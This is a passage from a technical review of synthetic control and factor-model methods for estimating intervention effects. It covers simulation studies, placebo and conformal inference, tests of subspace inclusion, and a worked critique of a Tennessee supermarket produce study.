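Their first simulation tested which weights the regression recovers. They generated 128, 256 or 512 control series. The number of underlying factors was the cube root of the number of series, so 512 controls followed eight factors. They drew the true weights $\beta$ from a normal distribution and added noise with variance 0.2 to both the controls and the treated outcomes. As the training period lengthened, the estimated weights approached $w^*$, the set with the smallest sum of squares among those that give the same outcomes as $\beta$. The distance between the estimated weights and $\beta$ stayed roughly constant.

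With 512 controls and eight factors, the squared entries of $\beta$ sum to about 512, and those of $w^*$ to about 8. Measured by the sum of squares, more than 98% of $\beta$ had no influence on the treated unit in training, so no method could have recovered that part from the training data.

When Agarwal and colleagues plotted the error curves for the three sizes against $n/(r^2\log p)$, where $n$ is the number of training periods, $r$ the number of factors and $p$ the number of controls, the curves roughly coincided. Doubling the number of factors therefore requires about four times as many training periods for the same accuracy, while adding controls requires very few more.

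The second simulation changed the behaviour of the factors after training. There were 1,000 controls, 1,000 training periods and 1,000 evaluation periods. Agarwal and colleagues built the noiseless control table as

$$X=UV',$$

where each row of $U$ holds the factors in one period and each row of $V$ holds the loadings of one control. The training factors came from a normal distribution with variance 1. For the evaluation period, the study kept $V$ and drew new factors from four distributions: normal with variance 1, normal with variance 5, and uniform with each of the same two variances. Only the first matches the training data, but the forecast errors were roughly equal in all four cases, at noise variances from 0.1 to 1.

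This is encouraging for an analyst forecasting through an unusually large boom or slump, but the size of the table probably helped. Any mistake in the estimated response to a factor matters more when the factor moves further, and a fivefold increase in the factor's variance multiplies that part of the squared error by five. Such mistakes are tiny with 1,000 periods and 1,000 controls, but they would be larger with 52 weeks and 43 stores, and a big slump would magnify them.

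The third simulation separated two conditions that are easy to confuse, namely whether the later control data have the same distribution as the training data and whether they satisfy subspace inclusion. It used the same training design and two evaluation sets:

| Evaluation set | Factors | Loadings | Same distribution as training? | Subspace inclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $U'V'$ | New, with variance 5 | Unchanged | No | Yes |
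| $UV_{\text{new}}'$ | Unchanged | New, from the original distribution | Yes | No |

(In the first row, $U'$ is a new table of factors.)

The mean squared error was almost a thousand times larger for the second set, although a histogram of its values would look just like one of the training data. The second set differed from the training data in which controls moved together. Stable averages and variances among the controls after an intervention are therefore not evidence of subspace inclusion.

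The factor of a thousand probably overstates the effect of a typical violation, because the second set replaces every control's response to every factor at once. The paper does not give the number of factors for this simulation, but if it was ten, as in the paper's example of an elbow plot, the old patterns would account for only about 1% of the variation in the new ones. The true outcomes depend on all of $\beta$, including the 99% that training could not reveal, so the regression has almost no relevant information to forecast from. A real violation is more likely to resemble the earlier example, in which a new factor raised one control out of three and made the forecast 50% too high. Agarwal and colleagues did not simulate such intermediate cases, which would be more useful for judging how much departure an analyst can tolerate.

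### Comparisons by outsiders

Researchers who propose a method usually also design its test, as in the two studies above and the tests of FOCUS and the harmonic synthetic control. The same ideas about how data behave therefore guide both the method and the simulation, even if the scoring is unbiased.

O'Neill, Kreif and colleagues (2020), in *A comparison of methods for health policy evaluation with controlled pre‐post designs*, based their simulation on an English scheme that paid hospitals extra for following best practice in treating hip fractures. None of them had proposed any of the methods they compared. Of these methods, generalised synthetic control is the most similar to principal component regression. They generated 500 data sets in which the true average effect was 1, with 62 treated and 49 control hospitals, between 6 and 18 training periods, and 4 evaluation periods.

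In most scenarios the treated hospitals had higher loadings on two factors that rose steadily, so the gap between treated and control hospitals widened by 0.6 per period even without the scheme. The paper labels its results root mean squared errors, but they are evidently mean squared errors. With 18 training periods, for example, difference-in-differences has a bias of $11\times0.6=6.6$, whose square is 43.6, and the published figure is 43.74. The table therefore gives the square roots of the published figures for 18 training periods:

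| Scenario | Difference-in-differences | Synthetic control | Interactive fixed effects | Generalised synthetic control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel trends | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Widening gap | 6.61 | 2.11 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Widening gap, effect differs between hospitals | 6.61 | 2.11 | 1.37 | 0.26 |
| Widening gap, average treated hospital within the controls' range | 3.28 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
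| Widening gap, plus a shock of 2 to treated hospitals only | 8.62 | 3.86 | 2.09 | 2.07 |

Synthetic control did badly when the average treated hospital lay outside the range of the controls and well when it lay inside, as one would expect from the constraint on its weights. The interactive fixed effects model uses the same factor structure as generalised synthetic control but also estimates the factors from the treated hospitals' outcomes after the intervention. When the effect varied with a hospital's hidden characteristics, the model wrongly attributed part of that variation to shared movements, and its error rose from 0.24 to 1.37. Generalised synthetic control takes its factors from the control hospitals alone, and its error did not change. This difference independently supports keeping the treated units' later outcomes out of the forecast, as Tierney and colleagues do.

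Shorter training raised the error of generalised synthetic control in the widening-gap scenario to 0.58 with six periods, still far below the 3.0 for difference-in-differences. But the task was easier than it looks, because both factors rise in a straight line, one twice as steeply as the other. They therefore act as a single factor, and even a separate linear trend for each hospital would capture them. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that their factor model was correctly specified. They do not report coverage, so their study does not test the main advantage that Tierney and colleagues found.

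In the last row of the table, a shock of 2 that hit only the treated hospitals at the same time as the scheme added about 2 to the error of both factor methods. Such a shock biases every method in the same direction, so agreement between methods would not rule it out.

Agreement between methods is only limited evidence that their estimates are right. The review *Assessing the causal effect of binary interventions from observational panel data* (Samartsidis, Seaman and colleagues, 2018) applies five methods to German reunification. Four of them reproduced West German GDP per head before 1990 almost perfectly. Their estimates of the average annual loss from 1990 to 2003 were $1,322 for synthetic control, $1,473 for an unrestricted regression on the other countries, $1,546 for generalised synthetic control and $1,629 for CausalImpact. Difference-in-differences gave a gain of $604, but the review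 had already rejected its assumption of parallel trends because the gap between West Germany and the other countries had been growing before reunification. The other four estimates are close, but they all rely on the same 16 countries, so the spillovers that Vrotsos and West allowed for, or a separate shock to Germany alone, would make all four wrong.

Samartsidis and colleagues conclude from the simulations published by then that no method is best everywhere. Each study finds settings in which one method performs best, and its results may not apply to data generated differently. They advise choosing a method based on the number of controls, the number of training periods, and the ratio between them. Factor methods need at least a moderate number of both, while synthetic controls and CausalImpact depend mainly on a long training period.

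Pickett, Hill and Cowan (2026), in *Synthetic Control Misconceptions*, find that closeness of fit before the intervention is a poor guide for choosing between synthetic control methods, or between versions of the same method. Their simulations are calibrated to data from Alaska, which has paid its residents an annual dividend from oil revenues since 1982. They therefore argue against running several methods and keeping the one that fits the training period best.

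Seemingly harmless settings can also change a synthetic control. Analysts who describe a population by the shares in several categories usually leave one category out, and the choice of which one does not affect the predictions of an ordinary regression. But a common way of setting the importance of each characteristic uses squared regression coefficients, which do depend on the omitted category. In an example from Pickett and colleagues, the importance of an unrelated predictor is 25%, 28% or 46%, depending on which of three categories is omitted.

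Their warning about fit applies less to the predictive likelihood, which penalises overfitting, but it too measures a model's performance only in the training period.

Pickett and colleagues also note that few studies have tested these methods with short training periods and an unknown process behind the data. Simulations calibrated to real data partly fill this gap, but the researcher still has to specify the process that generates the data. Researchers can avoid that step by using real series for which the counterfactual is known.

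## Checks on real series where the answer is known

$Y(0)$ is the recorded outcome before an intervention and in units that never receive one. An analyst can hide part of that record, forecast it and measure the error. But $Y(0)$ is never recorded for treated units after the intervention, so each check covers only some of the ways the real forecast can go wrong.

### Five checks within a study

| Check | Procedure | Problems it can reveal | Problems it must miss |
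|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out forecasts | Train on the early part of the training period and forecast the rest | Overfitting, drifting coefficients, intervals that are too narrow | Anything that changes later |
| Placebo date | Run the full analysis as if the intervention had come earlier | Effects where there were none, responses in anticipation | Shocks that coincide with the real date |
| Placebo units | Treat each control as if it had received the intervention | The usual size of forecast errors in the evaluation period | Shocks and trends peculiar to the treated unit |
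| Leaving out one control | Repeat the analysis without each control in turn | Dependence on a control that had a spillover or a shock of its own | Spillovers and shocks that reached many controls |
| Unaffected outcome | Forecast something at the treated unit that the intervention cannot have changed | Local events such as a rival opening next door | Events that affect only the outcome of interest |

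Held-out forecasts are most informative when they cover the same length of time as the real one. With 52 training weeks and 16 evaluation weeks, the closest test is to fit the model on the first 36 training weeks and forecast the other 16. This gives only one 16-week total, so a success is weak evidence, because a nominal 95% interval with 70% true coverage would still pass 70% of the time. Repeating the forecast from several starting dates gives more errors to examine, although the forecast periods overlap. If the analyst also used those errors to choose the number of components, they will be smaller than the errors to expect later.

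Kellogg, Mogstad and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Matching and Synthetic Control to Trade Off Biases*, tuned their estimator this way on Spanish regional data for 1955–1969, forecasting one year ahead from seven successive dates. They also tried scoring forecasts several years ahead, but this did not systematically reduce the later errors. That result is mildly reassuring for analysts who choose $h$ by one-step forecasts.

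Leaving out one control is most useful as a check when a few controls have large weights. Utah makes up a third of synthetic California, so a shock of 10 packs in Utah alone would move the forecast by 3.3 packs. A forecast from principal components spreads the weight so widely that it will nearly always pass this check. Leaving out a whole group at once, such as all the control stores in one town, is more useful for these forecasts.

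Of the five checks, only the one that uses an unaffected outcome can detect a local shock at the treated unit after the intervention. If a chain changes how it displays fresh produce and sales of light bulbs at the treated stores also fall below their forecast, those stores have probably lost customers for some other reason. But the check would miss a new greengrocer next door, which would reduce sales of produce but not of light bulbs. The intervention may also affect light bulb sales, because shoppers who come for better produce may buy light bulbs too.

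### Placebo units and their p-values

To get a p-value from placebo units, the analyst runs the procedure for each of the $N$ units, counting the treated one, and summarises each unit's gaps in a number $R_i$. For California this was the ratio of the squared errors after and before the law. If unit 1 is the treated unit, the p-value is the share of units whose number is at least as large as its own:

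$$p=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\{R_i\ge R_1\}.$$

The sum always includes the treated unit, so $p$ moves in steps of $1/N$ and cannot be smaller than $1/N$. With 20 units the minimum is 0.05, however large the effect. With the 17 Spanish regions in the Basque study it is 0.059, so no effect could be significant at the 5% level. If California had ranked second of the 39 states instead of first, its p-value would have been 0.051 instead of 0.026. Analysts often drop placebo units that the method fits badly, which raises the minimum further.

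Lei and Sudijono (2024), in *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests*, propose leaving out two units at a time, so the number of comparisons grows with $N^2$ instead of $N$. They tested this on random sets of 30 control states, adding an artificial effect to one state in each set. The ordinary test has no power at the 2% level because its smallest possible p-value is 1/30, or 3.3%. The new test could detect large effects at that level, and its average false positive rate was below 2%, although their theorem guarantees only that the rate is at most 3.3%. For California, the new p-value is 0.024, close to the old one.

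Both tests assume that every unit was equally likely to receive the intervention. Lei and Sudijono measure how much this matters by letting each state's probability differ from $1/39$ by a factor of up to $\Gamma$ in either direction. The result for California can lose significance at the 5% level once $\Gamma$ reaches about 1.4, when California's probability could be anywhere from 1.8% to 3.6%. They call the result robust to moderate confounding, but it looks fragile for a law that voters chose in a state where smoking was already falling faster than elsewhere. The ordinary test is slightly more robust. Because California ranks first, the test's p-value under unequal probabilities is California's own probability, which would have to be nearly twice the average to reach 0.05.

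The units must also have comparable forecast errors. *Identification and Inference for Synthetic Controls with Confounding* (2023) states this as a symmetry condition on the units in the placebo test. The condition can fail when treated units chose the intervention. *Incentive-Aware Synthetic Control* (Ngo, Harris and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a streaming service that offers both a yearly subscription and payment per use. Heavy viewers tend to subscribe, and there may be no combination of light viewers that reproduces their behaviour. Light viewers can reproduce one another well, so placebo tests on them would give small errors and make the forecast for heavy viewers look much more accurate than it is.

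When there are many treated units, the analyst can draw placebo groups instead of single units. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025), a study of notes that users attach to misleading posts, estimates an effect for every post in the pooled sample. It then repeatedly draws a random group of posts, equal in number to those that had notes, and averages their estimated effects. With 16 treated stores out of 59, there are about 110 trillion possible groups, so the minimum p-value is no longer a constraint. The test still makes the strong assumption that every group was equally likely to be treated. If a company changes all its stores in one part of a state and none in another, it has in effect chosen between two regions, and shuffling individual stores exaggerates the evidence.

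### Comparing periods instead of units

Conformal inference compares the treated unit's errors after the intervention with its own errors at other times. Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu (2017), in *An Exact and Robust Conformal Inference Method for Counterfactual and Synthetic Controls*, start from a supposed effect and check whether it would make the later errors unusual. To test whether the California law cut sales by 20 packs in 1989, for example, the analyst would:

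1. add 20 packs to California's actual sales in 1989, which gives the counterfactual if the supposed effect is right;
2. fit the weights to all 20 years from 1970 to 1989, including the adjusted one;
3. count how many of the 20 residuals are at least as large in absolute value as the one for 1989, including that one;
4. divide the count by 20 to get the p-value.

If the count is 5, the p-value is 0.25 and −20 stays in the confidence interval. Repeating this for a grid of supposed effects gives the whole interval. For an effect that lasts several periods, the analyst shifts the residuals along in time, wrapping the end round to the beginning, and after each shift recalculates the total size of the residuals that fall in the evaluation periods. This preserves the dependence between neighbouring periods but allows only as many arrangements as there are periods. The smallest possible p-value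 is therefore 1/31 for the California data and 1/68 for a study with 52 training weeks and 16 evaluation weeks.

Step 2 fits the weights to all periods under the supposed effect, whereas every other method here keeps the treated unit's later outcomes out of the fit. This treats the training and later periods alike. Weights fitted to the training period alone make the training residuals too small, so ordinary later errors look exceptional. In a simulation by Chernozhukov and colleagues with 19 training periods and 50 controls, a nominal 10% test had close to the right false positive rate with this step and a badly distorted rate without it.

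The method does not require random assignment, and only the treated unit needs a good model. It assumes that the errors would have behaved in the same way before and after the intervention. This assumption fails if the gap behaves like a random walk or if a shock hits the treated unit in the evaluation period. Chernozhukov and colleagues applied the test to a Rhode Island judge's unexpected decriminalisation of indoor prostitution in 2003 and found a significant fall in gonorrhoea among women. Anticipation is unlikely because the decision was a surprise, but something else may have changed in Rhode Island at the same time.

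Prediction intervals offer another route. Cattaneo, Feng and Titiunik (2019), in *Prediction Intervals for Synthetic Control Methods*, divide the error of the estimated effect into two parts. If $x_t$ holds the controls' outcomes, $\hat w$ the estimated weights and $w_0$ the best weights available under the constraints, then

$$\hat\tau_t-\tau_t=\underbrace{e_t}_{\text{new error after the intervention}}-\underbrace{x_t'(\hat w-w_0)}_{\text{error in the weights}}.$$

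They simulate the error in the weights, taking the constraints into account. The new error is harder to handle because nobody observes it. They suggest several ways to bound it and advise checking how much the conclusion depends on which one is used. *scpi* (2022) presents software for these intervals.

The final interval adds the two bounds, which makes it conservative. Suppose both errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the analyst allows each a 2.5% chance of exceeding its bound. Each bound is then 2.24, and the interval is the estimate ± 4.5, which has coverage of about 99.8%. An exact 95% interval would be the estimate ± 2.8. The dynamic model of Tierney and colleagues simulates both errors together, which avoids the excess width, but its coverage depends on the model being right.

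### Testing for new patterns among the controls

Subspace inclusion, the condition that the controls keep moving in patterns already seen in training, is one of the few assumptions that analysts can test directly. Agarwal, Shah and Shen (2020), in *Synthetic Interventions*, compare the leading components of the controls before and after the intervention. Let the columns of $\hat V_{\text{pre}}$ hold the control weights for each leading component of the training data, and let $\hat V_{\text{post}}$ do the same for the $r$ leading components of the evaluation data. The test statistic is

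$$D=\big\|(I-\hat V_{\text{pre}}\hat V_{\text{pre}}')\,\hat V_{\text{post}}\big\|_F^2,$$

where the double bars with a subscript $F$ and a square mean the sum of all squared entries. The matrix in brackets removes everything that the old patterns can explain, so $D$ is 0 if the new patterns are combinations of the old ones and $r$ if they have nothing in common.

Noise makes $D$ positive even when the condition holds, so the test needs a threshold. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the formal threshold at level $\alpha$ is

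$$4r\,(a^2+b^2+a),\qquad a=\frac{\sigma\big(\sqrt T+\sqrt c+\sqrt{\log(2/\alpha)}\big)}{s_{\text{pre}}},\quad b=\frac{\sigma\big(\sqrt K+\sqrt c+\sqrt{\log(2/\alpha)}\big)}{s_{\text{post}}},$$

with $c$ controls, $T$ training periods and $K$ evaluation periods. The sizes of the weakest true patterns are $s_{\text{pre}}$ and $s_{\text{post}}$. This threshold is useless in small samples. Take 43 stores, 52 training weeks, 16 evaluation weeks and a single factor that moves every store as much as the store's own noise does. The threshold at the 5% level is then 2.7, but $D$ cannot exceed 1, so the test can never reject.

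In their applications, Agarwal and colleagues instead use a rule of thumb, rejecting if $D$ exceeds $0.05r$, meaning that more than 5% of the new patterns lies outside the old ones. In the same example, noise alone would make $D$ about 0.08, so the rule would tend to reject even though the condition holds exactly. It can also miss serious errors. In the earlier example with three controls, the rule would miss a new factor that raised the third control by 2, because only 3% of the resulting pattern is new, but principal component regression would forecast 8 instead of 6. It is sensible to also calculate $D$ for a false intervention date within the training period, to see how large it gets when nothing has happened.

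Agarwal and colleagues applied the rule to two of the best-known synthetic control studies:

| Study | $D$ | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism in the Basque Country | 0.01 | 0.05 | Pass |
| California's tobacco law | 1.64 | 0.15 | Fail |

The threshold of 0.15 implies three components, so 55% of the later patterns among the control states lay outside the earlier ones. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the failure may cast doubt on any linear combination of control states for California, including the original study's. Their result deserves attention, but it needs to be recalculated because some of the reported numbers are inconsistent. They state that California would pass with a limit of 48%, which does not match their own figures, and they list 29 training years and 12 evaluation years for a 31-year series. The statistic also counts every component equally, so an entirely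 new third component that accounted for 1% of the variation in the later data would add as much to $D$ as a complete change in the first.

### Forecast errors in real panels

Researchers can also use placebo units on a larger scale to compare methods. Several of these comparisons include matrix completion, a close relative of principal component regression. It fits a factor model to all the outcomes without the intervention, including the treated units' outcomes from the training period, and penalizes the sizes of the components instead of fixing the number of factors.

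*Matrix Completion Methods for Causal Panel Data Models* (2017) removes California from the smoking data, treats some of the other 38 states as if they had received an intervention, and forecasts their cigarette sales. When all of these states started at once, difference-in-differences generally did badly. The original synthetic control also did badly with short training periods, and a penalised regression on the control states did best. With long training periods, every method except difference-in-differences did well. When the states started at different times, matrix completion did best, probably because it could also use the treated states' own earlier outcomes.

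The same paper uses daily returns on 2,453 stocks, in panels ranging from 490 stocks over 10 days to 10 stocks over 490 days. Regression on other stocks failed when there were few days, and regression on earlier days failed when there were few stocks. Matrix completion matched the better of the two at both extremes and beat both for 70 stocks over 70 days.

Athey, Bayati and colleagues (2019), in *Ensemble Methods for Causal Effects in Panel Data Settings*, report numerical errors for a similar exercise with the GDP of the 50 American states and the District of Columbia. They took each state in turn and forecast its outcome one quarter ahead. The table gives root mean squared errors, where "ensemble" is a weighted average of the other three methods:

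| Outcome and number of quarters | Penalised regression on other states | Regression on earlier quarters | Matrix completion | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log GDP, 10 | 0.44 | 1.64 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Log GDP, 25 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Log GDP, 100 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Log GDP, 270 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Growth rate, 10 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Growth rate, 25 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
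| Growth rate, 100 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Growth rate, 270 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The factor model did well for log GDP, but for growth rates the choice of method hardly mattered once there were 25 quarters of data. The ensemble was never far behind the best single method, which supports averaging over models when none is clearly right. But the errors in forecasts one quarter ahead are of limited help to someone who needs to forecast several years ahead.

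These exercises give every unit the same chance of becoming the pretended treated unit. Real interventions go to units that differ from the rest, and Arkhangelsky and colleagues show how much this can matter. They fitted a factor model with four factors to real data, simulated outcomes from it, and chose the treated units either at random or with probabilities that reflected real differences in policy or institutions. The wage data cover 50 states over 40 years, and the GDP data cover 111 countries over 48 years. The true effect is zero, so the root mean squared errors in the table are pure forecast error, in units of the outcome's standard deviation:

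| Outcome and choice of treated units | Synthetic difference-in-differences | Synthetic control | Difference-in-differences | Matrix completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State wages, random | 0.023 | 0.026 | 0.044 | 0.031 |
| State wages, by minimum-wage laws | 0.027 | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.035 |
| Country GDP, random | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.127 | 0.061 |
| Country GDP, by democracy | 0.034 | 0.047 | 0.207 | 0.063 |
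| Country GDP, by education | 0.035 | 0.062 | 0.172 | 0.050 |

The first column is their own method, which did best throughout. In the GDP data, difference-in-differences had almost no bias (−0.004) when units were chosen at random, but a bias of 0.187 when the choice depended on democracy. A placebo exercise with random units would have shown that it was imprecise but not that it was also biased. Neither matrix completion nor synthetic control was consistently better than the other.

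### When a good fit comes before a poor forecast

Kellogg and colleagues checked whether a close fit in training leads to a small error later. They used 13 Spanish regions that were not the target of the Basque conflict, training on data from 1955–1969 and forecasting GDP per person for 1970–1973. They left out three other regions because a synthetic control fitted them badly.

The comparison covers three methods. Matching takes a plain average of the regions with the most similar past. Synthetic control instead reproduces the past as closely as it can, even if that means averaging regions that are very different from the treated one. This is safe only if outcomes are linear in the characteristics being averaged. If GDP depended on the square of some characteristic, regions with values of 2 and 6 would average 20, while a region with a value of 4 would have 16. The third method, which Kellogg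 and colleagues call MASC, is a weighted average of the other two, with weights chosen by held-out forecasts. All the figures are in dollars per person per year:

| Method | Fit error for the Basque Country, 1955–1969 | Average forecast error in the 13 placebo regions | Estimated cost of terrorism, 1970–1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic control | 76 | 125 | 894 |
| MASC | 98 | 97 | 982 |
| Matching | 154 | 157 | 1,088 |

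Synthetic control had the closest fit but not the most accurate forecasts. It fitted all 13 regions more closely than it fitted the Basque Country, yet its average error afterwards was 125 dollars, or 79% of a typical year's growth there. The closeness of the fit did not predict the later error. Murcia and Castile-La Mancha had the worst fits of the 13, but the later error was small in Murcia and large in Castile-La Mancha.

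The estimated cost of terrorism is still about seven times the typical placebo error, so ordinary forecast error probably doesn't explain all of it. The comparison makes the estimate look somewhat stronger than it is, because the placebo errors come from the first four years and the cost is an average over 28.

The controls must fit the treated unit reasonably well in the years used to choose their weights, because otherwise there is no reason to expect them to track it afterwards. Beyond that point, a closer fit may only mean that the weights match more of the noise. Errors in held-out years are better evidence because those years were not used to choose the weights, although they also precede the intervention.

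### Comparisons with randomised experiments

A randomised experiment provides a stronger test, because it includes a real intervention with its spillovers and side effects. The researcher estimates the effect from the experiment, then discards the randomised control group and tries to reproduce the estimate without it. Robert LaLonde began this line of work in the social sciences in 1986, when he found that standard econometric methods did not reproduce the experimental results of an employment programme. Later comparisons for training and welfare programmes had mixed results, and some methods came close on average but had errors large enough to mislead policy. Those studies mostly adjusted for individual characteristics, so they provide little evidence about forecasts from long series.

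Brodersen and colleagues' 2015 paper on CausalImpact reports a comparison closer to the present method. An advertiser had run a six-week campaign in a random half of 190 American market areas. The conventional experimental analysis and the forecast from control areas both gave an increase in clicks of roughly a fifth. The two estimates differed by less than 5%, though the forecast had the wider interval. A second forecast, which used data on search volumes instead of the control areas, gave a similar answer. These results are encouraging, but they come from a single campaign with a large effect, and the control areas in the first forecast had been assigned at random.

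*Synthetic Interventions* tests principal component regression against an experiment at an online retailer. The company had divided its customers into 25 groups of about 10,000 people and randomly offered the members of each group either no discount or a discount of 10%, 30% or 50%. Agarwal and colleagues kept the no-discount results for all groups, but for each discount they kept only eight or nine groups' results and hid the rest. They learned the weights from customers without a discount and used them to predict the hidden results. They also tested the method on deaths from COVID-19 in 27 countries, classified by how far people had reduced their movements. They hid one country at a time, trained on 20 days and forecast the next 15.

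The paper scores each prediction against a plain average of the other units with the same intervention. Converted into a ratio of errors, the median results are:

| Test | Intervention | Error as a share of the plain average's error |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised discounts | 10% | 0.14 |
| Randomised discounts | 30% | 0.10 |
| Randomised discounts | 50% | 0.10 |
| COVID-19 deaths | Small reduction in movement | 0.73 |
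| COVID-19 deaths | Moderate reduction | 0.45 |
| COVID-19 deaths | Large reduction | 0.96 |

The discount results look excellent, but they are not forecasts, because the training data and the hidden results cover the same eight days. The weights had to carry over only from one discount to another, not from one period to the next. The plain average is also easy to beat here, because the company had formed the groups according to how much time and money their members spent.

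The COVID-19 test does forecast forward in time, and the method's errors there are much closer to those of the plain average. This is partly because an epidemic is hard to predict in its first weeks and the countries with large reductions had few deaths to distinguish them. All six cases passed the rule of thumb for subspace inclusion, including the one in which the method reduced the typical error by only 4%.

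## A supermarket study followed from data to decision

Nobody knows the true effect in the supermarket study by Tierney and colleagues, but the company still had to make a decision. It had changed how 16 Tennessee stores stocked fresh produce and needed to know whether to change more. The data were each store's weekly revenue from produce. Two of the researchers worked at 84.51°, a Cincinnati company that also paid for part of the research. The first wave used 43 control stores, and a second wave in other states followed a year later:

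| Stage | First wave | Second wave | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 2 Feb 2020 – 30 Jan 2021 | 28 Feb 2021 – 26 Feb 2022 | 52 |
| Conversion of the stores | 31 Jan – 27 Mar 2021 | 27 Feb – 23 Apr 2022 | 8 |
| Evaluation | 28 Mar – 17 Jul 2021 | 24 Apr – 13 Aug 2022 | 16 |

One distribution centre had to supply all the treated stores in the first wave, so the company could not choose stores at random from the whole state. Most of the control stores are in another part of Tennessee. Spillovers are therefore unlikely, since few people would travel that far to buy vegetables. But local weather, tourism and employment can affect one group of stores and not the other because they are so far apart.

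The training data include only one spring, in 2020, when the pandemic began, and the evaluation ran through the next spring and early summer. Seasonal changes in spring 2020 therefore can't be separated from the pandemic's effects using the treated stores' data alone. The control stores went through the same months, but their data help only if they responded to the season and the pandemic in the same proportions as the treated stores.

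### Two models with the same score

The first principal component explained about 60% of the variance among the control stores, and the second another 10%. The predictive likelihood practically ruled out the models with three, four and ten components. The models with one and two components each ended training with a probability of roughly 50%. Because these two had predicted about equally well, Tierney and colleagues expected that averaging them would make little difference. The estimated increase in sales, which they call lift, turned out to depend heavily on the choice:

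| Model | Average lift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One component | About 5% | 3.4% to 7.0% |
| Two, three, four or ten components | About 1% to 2% | Includes zero |
| Weighted average of the models | Just above 2.5% | Includes zero |

One of the two leading models therefore implies a clear success, and the other implies a small gain or none. The agreement among the larger models does not show which is right, because they all contain the second component and the data had already provided evidence against three of them.

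The two models can score equally and still give different estimates of the lift because the scores measure accuracy only one week ahead. During training, the one-component model's drifting constant could make up for a slow movement that its single component missed, but the constant could no longer adjust after the intervention. The one-component model estimated a lift of 5.2% and the two-component model 1.5%, so the two-component model's sales forecast was about 3.6% higher. The second component had probably moved away from its usual level by then and stayed away.

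A rough reconstruction shows the effect of averaging. Suppose the lift is normally distributed under each model. For one component, use a mean of 5.2 and a standard deviation of 0.92, which match the published interval. For two components, assume a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The company might also need a lift of at least 3% to cover its extra costs.

| Weight on the one-component model | Median lift | 95% interval | Probability of a lift above 3% |
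|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.5% | −0.2% to 6.6% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 3.4% | −0.1% to 6.7% | 53% |
| 0.6 | 4.3% | 0.0% to 6.8% | 62% |

The difference between the log predictive likelihoods changes by only 0.8 from the first row to the last, and a single unusual week can produce a change that large. The median rises by 1.8 percentage points between those rows, while the interval barely changes. The published interval therefore deserves more attention than the published median, which lies below the one-component model's entire interval. In the middle row, disagreement between the models accounts for nearly four-fifths of the variance.

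The 53% probability of covering the costs is also an average of 99% from one model and 7% from the other. A manager who sees only the average would not learn that the decision depends on whether the second component belongs in the forecast. Tierney and colleagues do advise analysts to be aware of such differences, and they publish the results for each model.

A better way to choose between the tied models would be to hold out the last 16 training weeks and forecast the treated stores' total sales in them, which would test the models under the conditions in which they disagree. But those weeks run from October to January, so a good result would be only moderate evidence that a model forecasts well in spring.

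### Adding up sixteen stores

The larger treated stores showed little or no lift, while the estimates for the smaller ones were higher and more varied. The overall lift therefore depends on whether it is averaged across stores or calculated from total sales. If a store with sales of 200 gains 1% and a store with sales of 50 gains 6%, the average lift is 3.5%, but total sales rise by 2%. A company interested in revenue needs the change in total sales. Tierney and colleagues describe their overall figure as an average across stores in some places and as a change in total sales in others.

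The correlations between the stores' forecast errors were mostly weak, and more were positive than negative. The strongest positive correlations were between neighbouring stores, which suggests local influences that the controls did not capture. The negative correlations were between distant stores, so customers switching between treated stores probably does not explain them.

These weak correlations were enough to change the conclusion. The 95% interval for the model-averaged lift excluded zero when Tierney and colleagues treated the stores as independent, but contained zero when they included the correlations. Each store's forecast is the same in both calculations, so the difference comes entirely from how the errors combine across stores.

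In the equal-weight reconstruction above, reducing both standard deviations by a third would move the lower end of the interval from −0.1% to +0.4%. This would make the result statistically significant, but the company would know little more about whether a 3% lift is likely.

CausalImpact and generalised synthetic control gave much narrower intervals on the same data, with significant effects in scattered weeks. A new way of stocking vegetables is unlikely to work one week and fail the next, so Tierney and colleagues reasonably infer from this pattern that the intervals are too narrow. Their simulations also suggest this, though real sales data can't prove it. *Bayesian Dynamic Modeling of Multivariate Time Series* also found that modelling all series jointly was especially useful for estimating average effects, in a study of how expanding the American health programme Medicaid affected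 employment.

### The national park, the snowstorm and the largest store

Store TN 10, the tenth largest treated store, is near the Dollywood amusement park and an entrance to Great Smoky Mountains National Park. Its July sales are about double its January sales. No control store follows this pattern, and the dynamic model's estimate for TN 10 is far less certain than its estimate for any other treated store. The three competing methods gave narrow intervals and erratic effects for TN 10, so the dynamic model's wide interval is a clear advantage here.

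Even a wide forecast interval can be centred on the wrong value. The National Park Service closed all of Great Smoky Mountains National Park for 46 days in spring 2020. According to WBIR, a local broadcaster, the park had only 99,371 recreational visitors that April, most of them driving on a parkway that had stayed open. In 2021, the park set visitor records every month from January to June. The model therefore learned TN 10's spring sales from a year when the park was closed and forecast them for a year when it was unusually busy.

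Training also ended on 30 January, in the store's low season. With a discount factor of 0.95, the last 13 weeks of training would have just over half the total weight. Both problems would tend to make the forecast too low and the lift too high. If the lift at TN 10 were 20 percentage points too high, the simple average over 16 stores would be 1.25 points too high, which is half of the published estimate. Recalculating the average without this store would be worthwhile.

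Tierney and colleagues write that the snowstorm of February 2021 hit eastern Tennessee, where most of the control stores are, and missed the treated stores in the west. Weather records suggest that they swapped east and west. Tollefson and Joyner (2021), in *February 2021 Tennessee State Climate Summary*, report that the mid-month storms affected the west and middle of the state most. On 15 February the high was 15°F (−9°C) in Memphis, in the west, and 55°F (13°C) at an airport in the north-east. The National Weather Service says travel came to a standstill around Nashville. One treated store, TN 10, is in the east, beside the Smoky Mountains.

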